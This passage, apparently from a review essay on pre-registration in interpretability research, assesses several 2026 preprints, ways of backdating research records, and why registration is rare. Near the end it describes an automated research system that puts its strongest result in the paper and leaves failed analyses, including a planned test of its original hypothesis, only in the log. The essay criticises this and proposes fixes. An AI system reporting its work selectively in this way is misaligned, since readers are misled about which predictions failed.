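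One of the predictions failed because of a measurement problem. Zhu had predicted, with 70% confidence, that one pair of tasks would generate 1.3 to 2.0 times as much cross-term within each layer as another pair, but the measured ratio was only 1.02 to 1.15. An audit found that 75–90% of the measured quantity was rounding error from low-precision arithmetic, and that this error was about the same for every task. With more precise arithmetic, the ratio was 1.81 to 1.90, inside the predicted range. Zhu still counts the prediction as failed.

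Another failed prediction led to a new test. Zhu had expected that wrapping a prompt in an instruction template would reduce the cross-term generated inside the model, because the template greatly reduces the interference visible in the output. Instead, the internal cross-term grew by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. Zhu took this to mean that the template hides interference, and registered a prediction that removing the cross-term would have much less effect with the template than without it. The effect was 13 times smaller with the template. Zhu treated the unexpected result as exploratory and confirmed the new interpretation with a separate experiment.

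Zhu claims to have fixed 81 predictions, including those in the follow-up studies, before obtaining the data to test them. However, Zhu fixed the seven predictions about the main experiment after running two of the 1,296 planned cells as a pilot, and fixed six more after the first main results, though before the experiments they concerned. Zhu also describes two sets of data as frozen "months apart", but the project's first plan dates from August and the paper was out by early October, which leaves little room for a gap of months. This may just be loose wording, but the paper doesn't give enough dates to tell.

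Zhu used interpretability methods, intervening on internal activity and comparing the effects with controls. However, the study's main aim was to find out whether a popular measure is useful, and it does not explain how a model performs a task.

### Four pass marks for an explanation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, had the most ambitious aim of the three, a complete explanation of a network with 104,448 parameters. The network reads a string of brackets, tracks how deeply they are nested, and decides whether they match. McCann set four numerical bars that an explanation had to clear:

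- Its outputs must differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions.
- Its weights must match the network's, with a squared error below 0.001.
- Its predictions of what patching each component does must correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99.
- Its predictions of what ablating each component does must meet the same standard.

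McCann took these bars from an earlier "position piece", but gives no date or reference for it, so readers cannot compare the paper with the original plan.

The explanation met the last three criteria and narrowly missed the first. McCann acknowledges that the three passes are trivial. McCann had planned to write the explanation as a program and compile it into a second network, but the necessary software was unavailable. The explanation was instead the trained network itself, with notes on what each part does, so its weights were bound to match.

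The patching bar became trivial in a different way. The plan had been to predict each effect from the gradient of the model's error. Across five networks, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann switched to integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the whole path from a component's average activity a₀ to its normal activity a:

f(a) − f(a₀) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(a₀ + t(a − a₀)) · (a − a₀) dt.

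The left side is the effect that McCann measured by ablation. The right side equals it whatever the component does, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The correlation rose to 0.9996, but the "prediction" was now another way of calculating the measurement.

On the remaining bar, the first, the distance was 0.000174, or 1.74 times the limit. McCann reported this as a near miss and traced most of it to the network's uncertainty about nesting depth. But even this bar is a weak test of the explanation, because in practice McCann compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, and a network that solved the task by a completely different method could score just as well.

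The thresholds became harder to meet when McCann used one network's components to predict the effects in others trained from different random starting points. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, and the weights did not match. McCann proposed that this was because the networks do the same computation in internal coordinates rotated relative to one another. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activity worse than a constant guess. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two networks, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second network as on the first. The results were similar for nine versions of Pythia-70m.

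The rotation gives the paper its title, but it was not one of the four bars. McCann hypothesized it after the bars had failed, so it is an exploratory finding. The paper also lists five predictions for larger models. McCann marks three as confirmed by experiments in the same paper, and a fourth also rests on the paper's results. Only the fifth, that the pattern will hold in models with more than 10 billion parameters, was still open.

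McCann acknowledges one deviation from the position piece, a change to the training method. Elsewhere in the paper, McCann also reports replacing the planned explanation and the planned method of prediction, and testing on 10 million samples instead of 100 million. A reader who saw only the claim of "one deviation" would think the study had followed its plan closely.

### The records side by side

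| | Mini and colleagues | *Natural Ungrokking* | Zhu | McCann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | What steers a maze-solving network | Why a model loses a grammar rule | Whether the cross-term explains failed merges | Whether networks share the same internal structure |
| How far it is interpretability | Fully | Partly; the study of attention heads is exploratory | Largely, but it mainly tests a measure | Fully |
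| Fixed in advance | Questions for readers, with no analysis plan | Predictions, thresholds and scoring code | Predictions, controls and confidences | Four numerical bars |
| Where the record is | Public posts; the team's own predictions were private | A tag and dated amendments in the project's repository | Versioned plans and hashes, released with the code | A position piece without a date or reference |
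| Outcome | Several goals, as one option proposed; editing partly worked | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscoreable | 7 held, 4 failed, 3 split | Three trivial passes and one near miss; mostly failures between networks |
| Main claim predicted? | It was one of the options | Half of it; the other half contradicts a prediction | Partly; it changed as predictions failed | No |

### What a date can prove

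All three preprints relied on records that their own authors controlled, as Mahale controlled the record for the registered multiverse of circuits. This matters because version-control dates are easy to change. In Git, the most widely used system, the date on a commit normally comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to any day. Each commit also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, which fixes their order, but somebody could rebuild the whole sequence with false dates in a few minutes. The service that hosts a repository may have a record of when the author uploaded it, but the commit history doesn't show this.

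Zhu also released a hash of each follow-up plan. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different code. If a researcher publishes the hash before her experiment and the plan afterwards, anyone can confirm that she wrote the plan first. If she publishes both afterwards, readers can confirm only that the hash matches the plan. Even with early hashes, a researcher with three yes-or-no predictions could write eight plans, one for each possible combination of results, publish all eight hashes, and later reveal only the plan whose predictions came true.

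An outside registry such as the Open Science Framework closes most of these gaps. The researcher can't choose the date, and if the registry eventually makes every plan public, she can't quietly discard seven of the eight. But she may already have run the experiment before registering. Each training run for *Natural Ungrokking* took about half an hour, and all of them together took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor, so someone could finish them in a weekend and register the predictions afterwards. Nothing suggests that Li and Sreedhar did this, but an outside date would not rule it out. They claim only that they registered each prediction before reading the data it concerned, and readers have to trust them about what they had read.

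A random seed that nobody can know in advance makes it harder to register a prediction after seeing the result, as do the randomly chosen sentences in the sample registration. The seed is the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Suppose an effect occurs in 30% of training runs, and each run takes half an hour. A researcher who looks first will need about ten runs, or about five hours, to find three seeds that show the effect, and she can then register those three. If she registers the plan first and a public lottery picks the seeds the next day, all three will show the effect only 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the time.

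The researcher could still learn from other seeds that an effect occurs in almost every run, and then predict it for the new ones. Her prediction would not be blind, but the new runs would still be good evidence for her claim. Choosing conventional seeds is an easier but weaker safeguard. Li and Sreedhar used 42, 43 and 44, and Zhu used 42, 123 and 456, which don't look like the result of a search for favorable seeds. Li and Sreedhar also trained 18 runs with other seeds, registered two predictions about them, and say that they have not looked at the results. An independent group could have held the files from those runs for them, or could now train its own runs with the published code.

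Registering a prediction about an unreleased model gives the strongest protection for a claim about models in general, because nobody outside the developer could have already tried the experiment. McCann's prediction about models above 10 billion parameters would suit this approach well, since the test needs only two comparable networks and one batch of text. The developer's own staff would still need an outside group to run the test. The approach can't help with a claim about GPT-2 alone.

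It can also be legitimate to write a plan after seeing results, as Li and Sreedhar did when they changed the timing of the added sentences, and as Zhu did after the template result. They all then collected new data, and their plans were confirmatory for those data. A late plan can't make the earlier data confirmatory, so McCann's three "confirmed" predictions count only as descriptions of results already in the paper.

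### Failed predictions and easy ones

Failed predictions are some reassurance that the authors had not seen the results. Somebody who wrote the plan afterwards could have predicted everything correctly, and would have had no reason to give a 70% probability to a ratio falling in a range that it then missed. Near misses are especially reassuring, because the predictions would have been easy to adjust. One prediction in *Natural Ungrokking* failed by 0.008, and one of Zhu's replications missed a threshold by 0.1%.

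Even so, a dishonest author could include a few harmless failures to make a record look credible, so which predictions failed matters more than how many. Li and Sreedhar had to drop a theory and reverse half of their expected conclusion. Zhu had to give up two of three main expectations. These failures changed the papers' claims, which is stronger evidence than the failure rate alone that the plans constrained their authors.

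Easy predictions can make a record look more successful than it is. One of Zhu's seven successful predictions was that all the numerical checks would pass, which is a test of the software. In *Natural Ungrokking*, every scored prediction about destroying the pronoun rule came true, but a model can be expected to stop writing "she" when its training text pairs girls' names with "he". As Li and Sreedhar changed more pronouns, the accuracy of a simple program that counts sequences of up to five words also fell, from 100% to 17%, 8% and 0%. They note that this was to be expected, since they had edited the words the program counts.

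The maze team's method could help to identify easy predictions. If outsiders forecast each registered result before it is public, their forecasts limit how much a success can show. By Bayes' rule,

P(claim | success) ≤ P(claim) / P(success).

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 40% chance of being true. If she thought the prediction was 95% likely to succeed, its success can raise her confidence to 42% at most. If she thought it was 50% likely, its success can raise her confidence to as much as 80%. It is therefore well worth registering a question on which readers' estimates range from 12% to 80%, like the one about changing the mouse's goal without harming its abilities, as long as the researchers define beforehand what would count as a yes.

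## Why few interpretability papers are pre-registered

Studies like *Natural Ungrokking* seem to be rare in interpretability, but nobody appears to have published a count. The closest is a 2021 search by van Miltenburg and colleagues, which found only four natural language processing papers that mentioned preregistration. Members of their team led two of the four, and only one paper from outside the team shared a registration. A word search is crude because it counts passing mentions and misses researchers who fix their predictions in advance but call it something else.

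At least six interpretability preprints from 2026 report predictions or pass marks that the researchers say they fixed beforehand: Mahale's study of circuits, *Natural Ungrokking*, Zhu's study of merged models, McCann's study of a bracket-reading network, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Probably almost no interpretability papers up to 2025 were pre-registered, but that is an impression. Someone could test it by reading 100 randomly chosen papers from those years. If 3% of all such papers were pre-registered, a sample of 100 would contain none only 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time, so finding none would suggest a share below 3%.

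Registration is more familiar in academia as a whole than in interpretability. In *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Transparency in Research* (2024), a survey of 430 professors, 34% of those in the United States and 17% of those in India reported experience with it. But registration is also far from the norm in data visualization research, according to *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (Besançon, Nosek and colleagues, 2024). Visualization researchers often run experiments on people and analyse them with significance tests, much as psychologists do. So the distinctive features of interpretability can't be the only reason registration is rare there.

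Nobody seems to have surveyed interpretability researchers about why they don't pre-register their studies. Some conditions that might discourage them are well documented, but any claim about how much those conditions matter is conjecture.

### The time it takes to write a plan

One explanation is that a plan can take longer to write than the experiment takes to run. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that registration adds little work in their experience, partly because researchers who need ethics board approval must write a similar description anyway. But interpretability experiments, such as ablating heads in GPT-2, usually involve no human participants, so researchers have no such description to reuse.

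If the low cost of experiments were the main reason, researchers would register expensive experiments more often than cheap ones. The little evidence available doesn't fit that. Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions for experiments that were cheap to run, while visualization researchers rarely register even though many of their studies require recruiting participants. But the people who registered in 2026 may be unusually keen on the practice, so the low cost of experiments could still explain why others don't.

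Registering experiments in batches takes less work than registering each one separately. For *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, the researchers wrote down two batches of follow-up analyses with decision rules before running them, then added the outcomes without editing the rules. They also listed the analyses they had not registered and one planned check they never ran.

A plan can also be much stricter than it needs to be. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four registered studies of the software around a language model. The plan for the fourth study specified the graphics card and its driver, and allowed one change to them before a certain stage. Under the plan, any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". The researchers recorded a deviation, so they gave up their confirmatory claims for the whole study. Researchers who think all registrations work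 like this have a good reason to avoid them.

### What researchers think registration is for

*Embracing Transparency* (2024) reports interviews with early-career researchers in human-computer interaction. One participant thought researchers could not change a method after registering it. Another was unsure, but thought somebody had to approve the method before data collection could start, which is true of registered reports but not of ordinary pre-registration. Most participants thought registration was for quantitative research and made little sense for exploratory, qualitative work.

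These misunderstandings are documented in human-computer interaction. Interpretability researchers may share them because they work under similar conditions, but this is conjecture. Many interpretability papers contain no significance test. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, describes most mechanistic interpretability as fundamentally descriptive, in that it mostly covers what a model computes and not why the model came to compute it that way. A researcher who sees her work as description may think she has no hypothesis to register.

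Interpretability researchers often have a hypothesis they could register. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that language researchers typically have hypotheses even when they don't label them as such, and show this with three of the best papers from a 2018 conference. The claim that 26 attention heads carry out a task is a hypothesis, whether or not anyone calculates a p-value. Researchers may not think of registering because they don't run significance tests, but they can register a study without them.

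### Concerns in visualization research

Visualization researchers have discussed their reservations more openly. In 2021, Besançon and colleagues planned an online survey of the field's attitudes to registered reports. They wrote up the plan before collecting answers, as a kind of registered report, but the archive record of *Publishing Visualization Studies as Registered Reports* still lists the results as "Not available yet". Besançon, Nosek and colleagues later reported that respondents had several concerns about whether registration suits their methods, but did not say how many raised them.

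The later paper summarises a panel discussion held in 2022. The main reply there to the fear of being locked in is that a registration is "a plan, not a prison", and the panelists say they have often deviated from their own. One panelist, Tamarinde Haven, had helped develop a form for qualitative research, on which researchers state their initial beliefs and can update the plan as the study progresses.

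Miriah Meyer disagreed with the other panelists about design research, in which people build something, try it out and revise it many times. She argued that registration could do harm by imposing the values of hypothesis-testing science on work with different aims. The paper largely agrees with her about where registration is useful. It recommends registration for controlled experiments, evaluations of techniques, performance benchmarks and systematic surveys, but expresses less confidence about registering design studies and theory.

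Interpretability could be divided along similar lines. Testing a probe on new data or comparing two methods of finding circuits evaluates a technique, while looking through a network's neurons to see what is there is closer to design research. People who think the field is too young for pre-registration believe most interpretability work is of the second kind. If they are right, much of the lack of pre-registration doesn't need fixing. Nobody has measured how much of the field's work is confirmatory, so nobody knows how many papers should have been pre-registered but weren't.

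### Deadlines and places to submit a plan

Lan and colleagues write that authors work to deadlines and try to publish as many novel papers as they can, while checking existing work brings little prestige. This is plausible, but they give no data for it. These incentives could also discourage pre-registration, since writing a plan takes time and may commit the author to reporting a failure.

Deadlines probably explain the absence of registered reports better than the absence of ordinary plans. A registered report needs a venue willing to review it twice, which Besançon and colleagues think would be difficult to fit into the conference cycle in visualization. The shortage of venues is fairly well documented, at least in neighbouring fields. One visualization journal, the *Journal of Visualization and Interaction*, accepts registered reports, but van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal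 in natural language processing that offered them in 2021. The NeurIPS workshops on pre-registration seem to have ended that year.

Researchers can post a plan without anyone's permission. The Open Science Framework hosts more than 100,000 public registrations, according to Vaccaro. Researchers can also keep a registration private until they publish, and its time stamp can then help show that they had the idea first, so fear that a rival will steal the idea is not a strong objection.

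Venues could give researchers more reason to pre-register. Vaccaro attributes the spread of registration in the social sciences partly to convenient websites and partly to journal editors increasingly expecting it. Language researchers began filling in a reproducibility checklist when a major conference required it in 2020. Vaccaro would like some venues to create separate tracks for registered studies, and funders to consider requiring registration, as they already do for clinical trials.

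Requiring pre-registration would work only if reviewers knew how to assess the plans. Besançon and colleagues note that guidelines for reviewing registrations are scarce, and ask reviewers not to penalise reasonable deviations. Without such guidelines, an author who registers risks having reviewers hold her failed predictions and changes of method against her, while an author who doesn't register can leave them out.

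### Habits from machine learning and online forums

Interpretability also took many of its habits from machine learning, where researchers already guard against fooling themselves by scoring models on held-out data. But Vaccaro points out that experiments on the behaviour of AI agents often have no test set to hold back, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. Circuit studies have a similar problem, since there is no list of the correct attention heads to check results against. Researchers trained in machine learning may therefore be less protected from fooling themselves than they think.

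The field also has a tradition of public discussion after results are released. Lan and colleagues say that open online communities, such as the forum LessWrong and Discord servers, have driven many advances in interpretability. Their example is a LessWrong comment about Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between names. The commenter, a researcher, had tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces any activity that should not matter if the explanation is right. The commenter reported that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, much less than one would expect from the published score, but was unsure how to interpret the figures.

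Researchers who already get such checks on forums may see little need to pre-register, though this is conjecture. Forums could also support pre-registration, since researchers can post their plans there as easily as their findings. The maze team has already used an online post to collect predictions before publishing its results.

Psychologists also had a replication crisis to respond to. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the original studies repeated by the Open Science Collaboration had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this history and urges interpretability researchers to build their own safeguards. Nobody seems to have repeated a large sample of interpretability findings, so the field has no comparable figure. It also has less settled standards for judging its work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),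 a survey of the field, describes its scope and standards as still evolving. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to replicate work in interpretability and AI safety. If many of its replications failed, researchers might take more interest in pre-registration, as psychologists did.

### Reviewing papers continuously

Lan and colleagues propose a different remedy, a public platform where people can comment on a paper at any time and post results that don't merit a paper of their own, such as replications, negative results and half-finished experiments. Users would turn recurring advice into draft guidelines, debate them with links to the evidence, and revise them as methods change. Software would also trace which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so people could see which claims to reconsider if an assumption turned out to be false.

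They illustrate such an audit with an imaginary study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The researchers use activation patching to find the components responsible, and measure success by the probability of "urgent". The auditors repeat the analysis using the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, and several components no longer look important.

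A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that before patching, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 20%, "non-urgent" 10%, and all other words 70%. After patching, the figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled. But the logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, and it has fallen from

ln(0.20 / 0.10) ≈ 0.69

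to

ln(0.40 / 0.30) ≈ 0.29.

Patching made the model more likely to give one of the two labels, but less decisive between them.

The auditors tell the researchers to repeat the study with better metrics and to register those metrics in advance. This is one of the few places where Lan and colleagues mention registration. A reviewer who saw the plan could have caught the mistake before anyone ran the study. But a plan can only draw on what people know when they write it, whereas continuous review lets people apply a lesson learned years later to an old paper.

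Continuous review is weaker against unreported analyses, because reviewers who arrive after publication see only what the authors chose to include. Lan and colleagues hope to change this by giving people public credit for negative and partial results. Their platform would also let users post hypotheses, so it could serve as a registry if it dated those posts reliably. But it would depend on volunteers doing work that Lan and colleagues say currently brings little reward, and they acknowledge that it has no users yet.

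Researchers may at least be open to the idea. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey mainly of participants in a large machine-learning conference, found support for openness and concern about bias against resubmitted papers. In an earlier survey it discusses, 46% of respondents thought that publishing reviews would make reviewers less likely to criticise a paper strongly, which would be a serious drawback for a system meant to find mistakes.

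### Papers written by AI systems

Automated research systems could make it much cheaper both to search for a good result and to register a plan. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a dataset, chooses a question, runs the analysis and writes a paper. The paper tests the system on 36 datasets from fields such as seismology and pathology, but not on interpretability. With the main language model used, each paper cost about $2.63 and took 29 minutes. At that rate, someone could produce 20 papers from one dataset for about $53, in under ten hours, and publish only the most impressive.

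Parts of the process resemble pre-registration. Before the system can start an experiment, it has to write down a question, a hypothesis, a protocol and a result that would count against the hypothesis. Later checks require every reported number to appear in the output of a real program. If the paper reports several p-values, the system must state how many tests it ran and correct for all of them.

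The system's instructions explicitly guard against HARKing. At the end of the experiment, the system picks its strongest supported analysis as the paper's main finding. This analysis must survive the correction, show a clear effect, and not just be the best of many noisy tries. But the system must also leave failed and weak analyses out of the paper and keep them only in the log, even when one of them is the planned test of the original hypothesis. Over the 36 runs, the system left out 67 of 332 analyses, or about a fifth.

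The correction gives readers some protection because it counts even the tests that the paper omits, but it does not show that a prediction failed. Suppose such a system predicted that the backup heads in GPT-2 take over in sentences about lending. The test did not support this, but a secondary analysis found a strong effect of sentence length. The paper could then report only the effect of sentence length. The p-value might be sound, but readers would not know that the system's original hypothesis had failed. Simmons and colleagues wanted researchers to disclose this kind of omission.

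The system can also choose a new question up to twice if an experiment finds nothing. None of the 36 runs ended with a null verdict. If the count of tests restarts with each new question, testing three questions at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% chance of at least one false positive.

These problems would be easy to fix. The system already writes its hypothesis and protocol before the experiment, so it could automatically send them to an outside registry. It could also list the omitted analyses in an appendix. The time needed to write a plan would then hardly matter. The registry would have to receive and publish the plan for every run, including runs whose papers the owner discards. If somebody produced 20 papers and published one, readers could find the plans for the other 19.
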